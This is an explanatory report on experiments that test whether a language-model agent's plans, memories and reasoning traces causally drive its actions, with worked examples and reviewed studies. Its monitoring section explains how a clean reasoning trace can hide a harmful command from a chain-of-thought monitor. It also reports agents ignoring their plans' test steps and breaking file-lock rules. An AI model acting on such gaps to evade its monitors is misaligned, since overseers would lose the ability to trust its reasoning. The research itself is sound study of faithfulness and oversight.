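# Causal tests of whether an agent's written plans, memory and reasoning drive its actions

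## Plans, memories and reasoning in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation, writes text, acts through a tool or a motor, receives the result, and writes again. Much of the text it reads or writes looks like an account of its own conduct, such as a plan for the task, a lesson from an earlier attempt, or reasoning before a command. In this report, "intermediate text" means text of this kind, which comes between the agent's observations and its actions.

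Developers and users read an agent's written plans, memories and reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. Whether they can find out this way depends on how the text affects the action. The text may produce the action, be one influence among several, or accompany an action the agent would have taken anyway. Researchers test this by changing the text, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes.

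### The agent loop

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that runs the loop, executes tools, manages memory and enforces permissions. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the coding agents whose source code they examined, has a main loop of about twenty lines of Python. The program starts a list of messages with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a task description. It sends the whole list to the model, adds the model's reply, runs the shell commands in that reply, adds their output, and repeats. The loop ends when the agent finishes or the run hits a limit on steps, cost or time. Only the list and any changes the commands have made to the computer carry over from one step to the next.

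*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug repair that follows this loop. The agent, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-R1 as its model, opens nanops.py, the file with the bug (step 1). It writes a test that reproduces the fault and runs it (steps 2 and 3), edits the file (step 4), then creates and runs a more comprehensive test (steps 5 to 7). It edits the file again to handle corner cases (step 8), reruns the test (step 9) and submits the patch. By the second edit, the run has accumulated the instructions, the bug report, the contents of files, and the earlier commands with their output. *HAFixAgent* (2025) describes another repair agent, whose model receives the full history of its actions and observations at every step.

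Commercial agents use a more elaborate version of the same scheme. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's Codex, each new prompt within a turn is an exact copy of the previous one with the latest reasoning, tool call and tool output added at the end. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation passes a length threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. After that, an old plan or piece of reasoning may survive only in compressed form.

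### Where each kind of text enters

The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes at one step before it gives its action or answer. Most current agents take their pattern of thought, action and observation from *ReAct* (2022). That paper treats a thought as an action in the space of language, which does not affect the external environment and so returns no observation. A thought can therefore influence the agent's next action only by being part of the model's input when it generates that action.

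Systems differ in what they do with a reasoning trace once the model has written it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that the default chat templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of openly available models, delete earlier reasoning from the prompt and keep the replies. Codex sends earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form, together with a readable summary. Someone who reads only the summary therefore reads a different text from the one that can influence the next action.

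Plans usually enter the model's input at the start of a task. Sometimes the developer writes the plan into the system prompt. SWE-agent's standard plan is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, and the nanops.py run followed that order. In other designs the model writes a plan for the specific task, and the program places it in the input of an ordinary step-by-step loop. Codex also gives its model a tool, update_plan, for revising the plan along the way. In either case, the plan gets further from the end of the input as commands and outputs accumulate after it.

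Memories come from earlier tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, divide them into raw experience, a stored record of a past attempt with its observations and actions, and condensed experience, a short lesson or rule distilled from past attempts. For the bug-fixing agent, a raw experience might be the complete log of an earlier repair in the same project. A condensed one might be the single sentence "Check how a function treats empty arrays before changing its return value." When a new task x arrives, the program retrieves the memories that seem relevant and joins them to the task, so that the output y is

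y = π_θ([x; M_raw(x); M_cond(x)]),

where π_θ is the model with its fixed parameters θ, and M_raw(x) and M_cond(x) are the raw and condensed experiences retrieved for x. The model's parameters do not change. Whatever the agent has learned from its past in this way, it has learned as text in the prompt.

Production systems vary in who writes these memories. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a background process in Codex extracts them from recent sessions, a second agent consolidates them, and the program inserts them into new sessions. Hermes, an agent by Nous Research, keeps two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters and loads a frozen copy of them into each session. Many coding agents also load instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. People maintain these files, and in some systems the agents do too.

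### One input, many possible influences

All these texts end up in the same place. One can write the choice of an action at step t as

a_t ~ π_θ( · | s, p, m, h_t, r_t),

where s is the instructions and the task, p the plan, m the retrieved memories, h_t the history of actions and observations, and r_t the reasoning trace at the current step. The symbol ~ means that the program draws the action from a probability distribution, which the model computes from the entire input. The formula says nothing about how much each part counts. That depends on the parameters θ, and therefore on training, which may also have given the model habits that no text in the prompt mentions.

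A model can thus have a plan in its input and act on something else. Liu and colleagues call the plan in such systems "advisory" because the model reasons locally over its current context at each step, and nothing checks the resulting action against the plan. They suggest that the plan's influence may fade as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning fill the context. In one of their example runs, the prompt contained the standard four-phase plan, but the agent went straight from reading files to editing them and submitted its patch without writing a test.

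Developers can also build agents in which a program carries out the plan, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares agents of both kinds. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the simplest program of this sort, a loop in ordinary code that goes through the plan's steps and calls a predefined function for each. The component that turns a plan into single actions is called the executor, and here its code guarantees that the steps run in the plan's order. If the executor instead hands each step to another language model, the code no longer determines the actions within a step, because that model generates them from its whole input and the step's wording is only one influence on them.

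### Three roles for a text

Mouseli and Moayedi distinguish three things a reasoning trace may do. It may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes that can inform later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it. The same distinction applies to plans and memories.

Written reasoning can serve as computation because of how these models generate text. A transformer, the type of network most of them use, performs a limited sequence of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every token it writes becomes input for the ones that follow. Writing down intermediate results therefore allows a longer chain of operations than the model could complete if it had to answer immediately. If the bug in nanops.py appears only for one combination of three settings, the model may be unable to pick the right line directly from the test output, but able to pick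 it after writing out what the function does in each case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks like this, where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, from tasks where it tends to do so but doesn't need to.

Text that serves as storage can affect later actions. While reading the file at step 1, the model might write that a second function relies on the same return value. This sentence may have no effect on the next command, which creates a test, but still lead the agent to handle a corner case at step 8. Plans and memories, if they have any effect, serve mainly as storage, since they are written for later actions to use.

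When the text does neither, it only describes the agent's choice. For example, the test output may already have determined which line the agent will edit, and the trace then puts that choice into words. Without the trace, the agent would make the same edit.

A role depends on both the text and the action, so one paragraph can have several roles. Its first sentence may only restate the error message, while the next works out a value used in the command. A text can also influence an action without fully determining it. For example, a plan that raises the probability of running a test from one half to three quarters is a partial cause of the test, but a single run cannot reveal this effect.

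### Why agreement is not evidence of causation

What an agent writes can match its action even if the text did not cause the action, because both can draw on the same observations. Suppose that a failing test ends in an error at line 412, the agent writes in its trace "The condition on line 412 is wrong, so I will change it", and it then changes the line. The error message may have led to the trace, which then led to the edit, or it may have led to the trace and the edit separately. Comparing the trace with the edit cannot distinguish these explanations, because the trace and the edit would match under both.

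Observing more runs does not show whether the trace causes the agent's actions. If the agent edited the line named in its trace in a thousand repairs, the correlation would be strong, but a common cause would explain it as well as a direct one. The fact that a model generates its trace before its answer does not imply that the trace causes the answer either, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The input may have determined the answer before the model began writing the trace.

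Disagreement between plan and action is somewhat more informative than agreement. If the plan calls for a test and the agent submits without running one, the plan did not determine that action, though it may still have shaped others in the same run.

Experts cannot determine whether a written trace reflects an agent's reasoning just by reading it carefully. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. People can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but to judge accuracy that way they would already have to know how the model reached its output, and then they would not need the explanation. If an experienced programmer finds a trace entirely sensible, that shows only that the trace is plausible.

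The two arrangements would give different results if the trace changed while the observations stayed the same, which never happens in ordinary operation. If the trace leads to the edit, changing the trace to blame line 380 should shift the edit towards line 380. If the error message leads to both the trace and the edit, the edit should stay at line 412. Language models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can save the exact input, delete, reword or exchange one passage in it, and run the model again from the same point.

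### Causal dependence, post-hoc rationalization and faithfulness

A deliberate change to one input, with everything else held fixed, is an intervention. An action shows causal dependence on an intermediate text when the action, or its probability, changes under an intervention on the text's content. Write x for the rest of the input, T for the text and T′ for an altered version. The action a depends on the difference between T and T′ if

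P(a | x, T) ≠ P(a | x, T′).

The definition always compares two particular texts. An action may depend on which file a plan names but not on the reason the plan gives for choosing it.

Post-hoc rationalization is text that justifies an action without having helped to produce it. The literature on reasoning traces mostly calls this "post-hoc reasoning". *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines it as intermediate steps constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) refers to a pre-committed answer, which the model has settled on before its reasoning begins. "Post-hoc" here means after the outcome was fixed, which can confuse readers because the justification comes before the action on the page.

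Faithfulness is how far a text reflects what produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term in this sense and argue that it should be a matter of degree, because any readable explanation simplifies the process behind a decision. A strict standard would therefore fail every explanation without identifying which ones are good enough to use. Other authors use the word for something easier to measure. Zhao and colleagues define an agent's faithfulness to its stored experience as the causal dependence of its decisions on that experience. Interpreting a result about "faithfulness" therefore requires knowing what the researchers measured.

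Causal dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Lanham and colleagues stress that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful. For example, an agent may correctly write that it is editing line 412 because of the error message, even though it would have made the same edit without writing this. A trace may also improve the action only because the extra tokens allow computation that the words do not describe, or because the phrasing carries information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers still begin by testing for dependence because a text that affects the action has fewer ways of being unfaithful than one that does not.

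### What debuggers and overseers need to know

Developers need to know whether a text drives an agent's actions to decide what to fix. Suppose an agent keeps submitting patches without testing them, although its plan includes a validation phase. If its actions depend on the plan, clearer wording may fix the problem. If the plan has little effect, the developer has to look to the model's training or to a harness that rejects untested patches. Liu and colleagues also observe that without knowing whether an agent followed its plan, one cannot tell whether it solved a task through sound strategy or because it had seen the benchmark's problems in training.

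Some coding agents use plan approval as a safeguard. Barbaste and colleagues describe planning modes in Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe that let the agent read files but not change the project until the user approves a plan. Approval gives the user control over later edits only to the extent that those edits depend on the plan or another check confines them to it.

Whether written reasoning drives an agent's actions also matters for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers watch reasoning traces for signs of an intent to misbehave. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that needs reasoning, the incriminating reasoning appears in the trace in a form the monitor can read. An agent that needs the computation in its trace to carry out an action has difficulty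 acting on a harmful scheme without leaving signs of it. But if the trace only describes the action, a harmless-looking paragraph can precede a harmful command. A monitor may still catch misbehavior in that case, because models sometimes write down their intentions unnecessarily, but a clean trace offers much weaker assurance.

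## How to test whether a text causes an action

An experiment on an agent's text involves the text under study T, the action A, and the history H, which is everything else in the model's input, including the instructions, the earlier commands and their output. As in the example of line 412, the history affects the text, the text may affect the action, and the history may also affect the action directly.

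The same structure holds for memories, because the program selects them to suit the task. A plan that a developer wrote once for every task is an exception because the history doesn't influence its wording, although the history and the plan can both still influence the action.

Let p(A | h, t) be the probability distribution over actions when the input contains history h and text t. For one particular action X, the effect of the text is the change in X's probability when the history stays fixed and the text changes:

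text effect = p(X | h, t₁) − p(X | h, t₀).

The direct effect of the history is the change when the text stays fixed and the history changes:

history effect = p(X | h₁, t) − p(X | h₀, t).

The second effect is "direct" because holding the text fixed blocks the history's other route to the action, the one through the text.

To measure either effect, a researcher has to insert a chosen text into the input instead of waiting for the model to write it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes doing this with a model that reasons about what it sees before making a navigation decision. The experimenters replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed trace recommending the right-turn exit. They did not change the visual input, the instructions or the model's parameters, so any systematic difference in the decision had to come from the inserted reasoning.

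### A swap with two histories and two texts

The following numbers are invented. A bug-fixing agent sees an error at line 412 in history 1 and at line 380 in history 0. Text 1 and text 0 are the reasoning the agent wrote for histories 1 and 0, respectively. Action X is editing line 412. A researcher runs each combination of history and text 100 times and counts how often the agent takes action X.

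| | Text 1 | Text 0 |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 80 | 20 |
| History 0 | 70 | 10 |

Ordinary operation produces only two of these cells, history 1 with text 1 and history 0 with text 0. Their counts differ by 70 points, but we can't tell from these two cells how much of the difference comes from the text. The swap supplies the other two cells. Changing text 1 to text 0 lowers the count from 80 to 20 under history 1 and from 70 to 10 under history 0, so the text effect is 60 points in both cases. Changing history 1 to history 0 lowers the count from 80 to 70 with text 1 and from 20 to 10 with text 0, so the history effect is 10 points. The two effects add up to the original 70-point difference.

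They add up because the text has the same effect under both histories. If the agent had taken action X only 30 times with history 0 and text 1, the text effect would be 60 points under history 1 but 20 under history 0, perhaps because the agent acts on its reasoning only when the error message agrees with it. No single number would then describe the text's influence, so the researcher should report both effects.

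Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this scheme to question answering under the name of causal mediation analysis. They changed a question such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" by putting Neptune in Vulcan's place, and had a model write reasoning for both versions. If Y₀₁ is the outcome for the original question with the reasoning from the altered one, and Y₁₀ is the reverse, then

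direct effect = average of (Y₀₀ − Y₁₀),
indirect effect = average of (Y₀₀ − Y₀₁).

The indirect effect corresponds to the text effect above. For GPT-4, it was 40 points on a set of commonsense questions, compared with a direct effect of 22. On math word problems, the direct effect was larger, at 30 points compared with 21. GPT-4 therefore depended on its reasoning to different degrees in different tasks.

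### Seven edits

The simplest edit is to delete the text and keep the history. If the agent then acts differently, the text mattered in some way, but the cause could be the loss of its content, of the computation its extra tokens allowed, or only of the input's familiar form. If the agent acts the same, it did not need the text for this action, but it may still have used it, because the history may contain the same information (redundancy). For example, when the researcher deletes a paragraph that identifies line 412 as the source of an error, the model can still find the line number in the error message. Removal is most misleading with a model trained to reason first, because a poor action may then be a reaction to an unusual input.

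In a truncation test, the researcher keeps the history and the first part of the text, then asks the agent for its action. If the action differs from the one after the full trace, something after the cut changed the agent's choice. If it is the same, the agent did not need the rest. Moving the cut shows the point after which the choice stops changing. But a cut can also break the format the model needs to answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports on a model that followed a fixed five-step procedure for questions with misleading documents. Cutting the procedure after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. That is below the 44.7% average for answering without any documents, so the loss of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The paper's explanation is that the cut left the model partway through an output format it could no longer complete.

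A researcher can insert a mistake into the text by changing a number, a fact or an inference, so that the text still looks like reasoning. If the action follows the mistake, the agent was using that part of the text. If the action stays the same, the agent may still have used the text. When the researcher keeps the original sentences after the mistake, they may still state the correct conclusion, and the model can take its action from there. When the model rewrites those sentences, it may notice the error and correct it. Only the second version includes the influence a sentence has by changing the sentences that follow.

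The inserted mistakes also have to be real mistakes. Lanham and colleagues had a language model write them and judged that at least 80% were plausible, so a fair number of the edits may have changed nothing important. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) avoids this problem by adding small random amounts to the numbers in a reasoning trace. It measures the effect of each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with all of them altered too. A step that has an effect only in the second case probably repeats something the model could already get from the earlier steps.

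A filler test replaces the real text with meaningless text, such as a row of dots. This keeps the history and the length but removes the content. The result is useful mainly when compared with the result of removing the text. If an agent does well with its own reasoning but badly both without it and with filler, the extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit. If it does badly without the reasoning but well with filler, the model can use the extra computation without the words. Models rarely see long rows of dots in training, so filler can itself hurt performance and make the content look more important than it is.

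A paraphrase test changes a text's wording but keeps its content. If the action changes, the phrasing may carry information that a human reader would miss, or the paraphrase may have accidentally altered the content. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that their paraphrases changed answers twice as often as their deliberate mistakes did, so they counted the paraphrases as corruption. If the action stays the same, the exact wording did not matter, but the agent may have either used the content or ignored the text altogether. Distinguishing these two cases requires a second test.

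A swap replaces the agent's text with fluent, complete text from a different situation and leaves the history unchanged. If the agent takes the action that suits the new text, its choice depends on what the text contains. If it keeps to its original action, the history may have had more influence, or the model may have detected the mismatch and disregarded the text. Two situations usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which part of the new text was responsible. Mouseli and Moayedi reduced this problem by making two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one file was initially locked, and exchanging the reasoning their model wrote for each. Reasoning also often ends by naming the action. The agent may then simply copy the name, so a large effect from the swap would not show that the preceding argument had any influence.

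In resampling, the model generates the rest of its text many times from a chosen point, while the history and the text before that point stay fixed. To test one sentence, a researcher compares the actions that follow it with the actions that follow when the model writes something else in its place. If the two sets of actions differ, the sentence shifts the agent towards some actions. If they do not, the agent tends to reach the same action anyway, possibly because the model writes the same idea a few lines later. Resampled edits are on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them itself at that point, whereas a hand-written mistake may be off-policy. Resampling takes many runs and cannot test a thought the model never has.

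### Controls

The program samples its actions, so two runs with the same input can differ. A researcher therefore has to repeat the unedited condition to see how much the action varies by chance. In the invented swap, 100 runs per cell are plenty for measuring the text effect, which is 60 points with a margin of error of about 11 points at 95% confidence. They are too few for the history effect. The difference between 80 and 70 has a margin of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance, and the average effect over both texts is only 10 points, plus or minus 8.

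Results can vary between runs even when the program always picks the most probable next token. Mouseli and Moayedi twice evaluated the same 400 prompts without reasoning and counted 21 rule-breaking commands the first time and 22 the second. They compared each edited condition with the unedited one from the same run. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, because commands from the same episode share a history and are not independent.

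Tests need to control for length because a longer text lets the model do more computation and moves the history further from the end of the input. To match length, Mouseli and Moayedi used as many dots as the original reasoning had tokens. Resck and colleagues replaced every character with a dot, which preserves the number of characters but not necessarily the number of tokens.

Inserting text can change a model's behavior whatever the text says, and a neutral edit measures how often this happens. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences recommending a particular move into the reasoning of an agent that moves through a grid. As a control, they inserted a sentence of similar form that named no move, which changed the agent's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A recommendation has to change the preferred move considerably more often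 than that before we can attribute the effect to its content.

For swaps, the matching control is a congruent pair, in which the history and the inserted reasoning lead to the same action. Okcu and colleagues compared 396 such pairs with 396 mismatched ones. With most of the reasoning in place, the agent's preferred move agreed with the reasoning in 98.5% of congruent pairs and 68.9% of mismatched pairs. The high agreement in congruent pairs shows that the procedure for inserting reasoning and asking for a move works, so the difference of about 30 points is due to the conflict with the grid in the prompt rather than the procedure.

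### A changed action and a changed success rate

An edit can change what an agent does without changing how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent repairs 60 of 100 bugs with its own plan and 60 with an altered plan, but with the altered plan it fails on 15 bugs it had repaired before and repairs 15 it had not. The success rate is the same, but the outcome has changed for 30 bugs. Probably more than 30 runs contain at least one different command, because different commands can lead to the same repair.

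Studies of causal dependence differ in whether they count changed answers or changes in accuracy. Paul and colleagues calculate their effects from accuracy. If a model gives one wrong answer with the original reasoning and a different wrong answer with the altered reasoning, its answer depended on the text, but the case adds nothing to the measured effect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests only questions the model had answered correctly, so every changed answer also lowers accuracy. The two measures then agree, but the test leaves out the model's failures, which are the cases a developer most wants to understand.

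Counting changed actions misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the model's choice. If an inserted mistake lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gives that answer. Resck and colleagues therefore record the drop in probability as well as the changed answers. They prefer to measure the drop in log probability, because an answer that starts at 0.3 can lose at most 0.3 in plain probability, which would make unconfident models appear to depend less on their reasoning.

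### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, made four of the edits a standard set. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to act as a helpful assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 reasoning traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

In the first test, researchers cut each reasoning trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer each time. In the second, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question was what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options,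 and chose 4.67%. In the third test, they replaced the whole trace with filler of varying length. In the fourth, they had the model paraphrase the opening sentences without seeing the question, then put the paraphrase back into the original prompt and let the model write the rest. They did not paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

For the first two tests, they plotted a curve of how often the answer stayed the same against where they had made the cut or added the mistake. The area above this curve is 0 if no edit changes the answer and approaches 1 if nearly every edit does.

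| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
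| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's dependence on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. The accuracy gain from reasoning did not predict this dependence well. On LogiQA, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the answers worse, which shows that a text can have a causal influence without helping.

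Filler did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing left it almost unchanged. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither the extra computation nor hidden information in the wording explained the benefit of reasoning in their model. Both results concern accuracy, so some individual answers could still have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The filler result may also not hold for later models, since Mouseli and Moayedi cite work from 2024 in which filler could sometimes replace the content of the reasoning.

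To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, removing the reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, and on six it changed them more often than for any other size they tried. They then controlled the difficulty by using addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Answers changed less often as the models got larger and as the problems got easier. A plausible explanation is that a model that can find the answer directly has little need for its reasoning. The researchers noted that they could not independently observe the process inside the model, so they could not decide how much weight to give each test.

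### The reply on model size

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment with three families of openly available models and partly reproduced the pattern. In the Llama 2 family, larger models changed their answers less often when they reasoned. In the much smaller Pythia models, dependence on reasoning rose with size and then fell, peaking at 1 billion parameters instead of the 13 billion found in the original experiment.

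The small models, however, often gave the same answer with and without reasoning because they favored a particular letter, whatever the question. To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter as before. They divided the original measure by this share:

normalized score = (share of same answers with and without reasoning) / (share of same letters after shuffling).

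Suppose one model always chooses A on four-option questions, while another knows every answer. Both give the same answers with and without reasoning, so both score 1 on the original measure and seem to ignore their reasoning. After the options are shuffled, the first model still always chooses A, so its normalized score is 1. The second follows the correct option to its new position, which matches the old one a quarter of the time, so its normalized score is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

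This correction gave the weakest models low scores instead of high ones and removed much of the rise and fall in the Pythia family. The normalized score closely followed accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation across models and tasks in a linear fit (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness, because under it a model's reasoning would count as unfaithful more or less whenever the model is good at the task.

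Some of this correlation probably comes from the correction itself. Accurate models, like the second invented one, rarely keep the same letter after shuffling, and dividing by that small share raises their score. The criticism also applies more to faithfulness than to causal dependence. A model that gives the same answer with and without its reasoning did not need the reasoning for that answer, whether it knew the answer or always picks A. The finding that large models often don't need their reasoning on easy questions therefore still holds. But the ranking of models by how faithfully their reasoning reflects their thinking no longer holds, and researchers still disagree about which measure could provide one. The differences between tasks in the truncation and mistake tests also stand, because the reply did not repeat those tests.

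### Current uses

Researchers now mostly use these tests to compare conditions, where a bias in the measure does less harm if it affects both sides equally. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared models before and after additional training on a specific kind of question. They adapted three of the tests to single cases. For example, if a trace has five steps and the model already gives its final answer after the second, they count two fifths of the trace as having mattered. On average, the additional training made the answers depend less on the reasoning.

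Resck and colleagues put the same questions to four models in eight languages. On questions that mainly require knowledge, changing one word of the reasoning to its opposite noticeably affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. Questions that mainly require reasoning showed no such increase. The researchers argue that the models can recall the answer without the reasoning in English but not in Yoruba. This fits what the 2023 experiments suggested about large models and easy problems, but here the comparison is between languages the same model knows more or less about. The models produced usable output for 97% of the English questions and only 35% of the Yoruba ones, which complicates the comparison. However, among knowledge questions with usable output in both languages, changing the word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80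 times and only in English 9 times.

In experiments on agents, the model outputs a command instead of an answer letter, and the history is much longer than an exam question. Removing reasoning from this history can also remove facts that appear nowhere else, and then the agent fails for lack of information. Mouseli and Moayedi prevented this by keeping every observation and executed command in the prompt under all conditions. Their agent could always work out the correct state of its files from the history, so any benefit from the reasoning had to come from how the model used information it already had.

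## Replacing the reasoning before an action

If an agent's reasoning only describes its choice, the agent should give the same command even after a researcher replaces that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with an agent that moves files and must work out which ones it is allowed to touch.

### A task with unstated lock changes

The simulated file system has three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. Each file is either locked or unlocked and sits in one of two folders, /logs or /archive. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

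The opening message gives the starting lock of every file. Three times in an episode, following commands two, four and six, a background job picks one file at random and toggles its lock, from locked to unlocked or the reverse. The agent sees which file the job changed, but not whether that file is now locked. It can work this out by counting the toggles since the last known state, or it can use a turn to run a command that reports the lock.

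The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Both can either reason before a command or give it directly, so the researchers could switch reasoning off without changing the model. Their main measure was the violation rate:

V = (attempts to move or delete a locked file) / (all attempts to move or delete a file still in /logs).

The file system blocks any attempt on a locked file, but the attempt still counts as a violation.

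In complete episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 130 of 570 attempts (22.8%). When it reasoned before every command, and the program deleted that reasoning before the next turn, it broke the rule in 14 of 737 (1.9%). For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to 4.8%. Reasoning also raised the share of fully successful episodes from 44% to 76% for Qwen3-8B and from 35% to 53% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the agents did not become safer by doing less. Also keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt made little further difference to the violation rate in these short episodes.

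Comparing complete episodes can't show what the content of the reasoning contributes, because an agent that reasons gives different commands early on and so faces different situations later.

### Five texts before the same command

Mouseli and Moayedi held the situation fixed by using 400 saved prompts per model, all from the third turn or later. They completed each prompt in five ways, varying what came before the command: nothing, filler of matched length, reasoning the model had written in a different episode, a correct table of every file's lock and location, or the model's own reasoning for that prompt.

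| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Rate (%) | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 | 49 | 21 / 52 | 40 |
| Filler | 27 / 58 | 47 | 21 / 53 | 40 |
| Reasoning from another history | 23 / 28 | 82 | 10 / 25 | 40 |
| Correct state table | 32 / 101 | 32 | 20 / 128 | 16 |
| Own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6 | 2 / 46 | 4 |

The agent rarely tried to move a file because on most prompts it did something else, such as checking a lock. A rate per attempt can therefore mislead if a text also changes how often the agent tries. Per 100 prompts, the model's own reasoning prevented 4.5 violations for Qwen3-8B and 4.8 for Qwen3.5-9B.

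Filler had no clear effect on either model, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit. This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found for exam questions in 2023. Computation may still matter, because a model may do much less useful computation over a row of dots than while writing an argument.

Reasoning from another episode is fluent and concerns the same task, but it describes the wrong state. Given such reasoning, Qwen3-8B attempted only 28 moves, 23 of them on locked files, as expected if it were carrying out decisions suited to the other episode. Qwen3.5-9B also attempted fewer moves, and the share on locked files stayed at 40%.

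Qwen3-8B's reasoning reached the 3,000-token limit in 106 of the 400 cases, and the program ended it there. The researchers generated the reasoning again with twice the limit and counted 4 violations in 59 attempts, so the cut-off traces had not distorted the result.

### Why a correct table did not make the actions safe

Qwen3-8B committed 32 violations with the table and 21 without it, even though the table contained the right answer for every file and stood immediately before the command. When the researchers asked the model about the locks with the table in place, it answered almost perfectly. If the agent's only difficulty were keeping track of the locks, the table should have helped as much as reasoning did.

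This is partly because the table made the agent move more often. Without any text, Qwen3-8B checked a lock on 155 of the 400 prompts and gave a move command on 79. With the table, it checked a lock on 18 and gave a move command on 148. A smaller share of its moves were violations, but it made so many more moves that the total number of violations rose. For Qwen3.5-9B, the lower violation rate and the larger number of moves roughly cancelled out.

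The agent also tried to move files that the table listed as locked, so it had the relevant fact but did not apply the rule. The complete episodes contain the same kind of error. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last explicit statement about the file's lock was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the agent did not have to count anything. Reasoning nearly eliminated violations on files whose lock had never changed.

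Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning in this task both updates the state when a toggle arrives and connects the state to the commands the rules permit. A table can replace only the updating. The format may also have affected the result, since the table followed an empty reasoning block and the model would not have written a table at that point.

### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

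The table test shows that the facts were not enough, but not what the agent does when its reasoning contradicts the history. To test that, the researchers used a swap, combining each of two histories with the reasoning for each version. The histories differed only in the opening lock of one log file, which no later message mentioned. The counts below are the pairs in which the agent tried to move the file.

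| History | Reasoning for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | Locked version | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | Unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | Locked version | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| File unlocked | Unlocked version | 45 | 41 |

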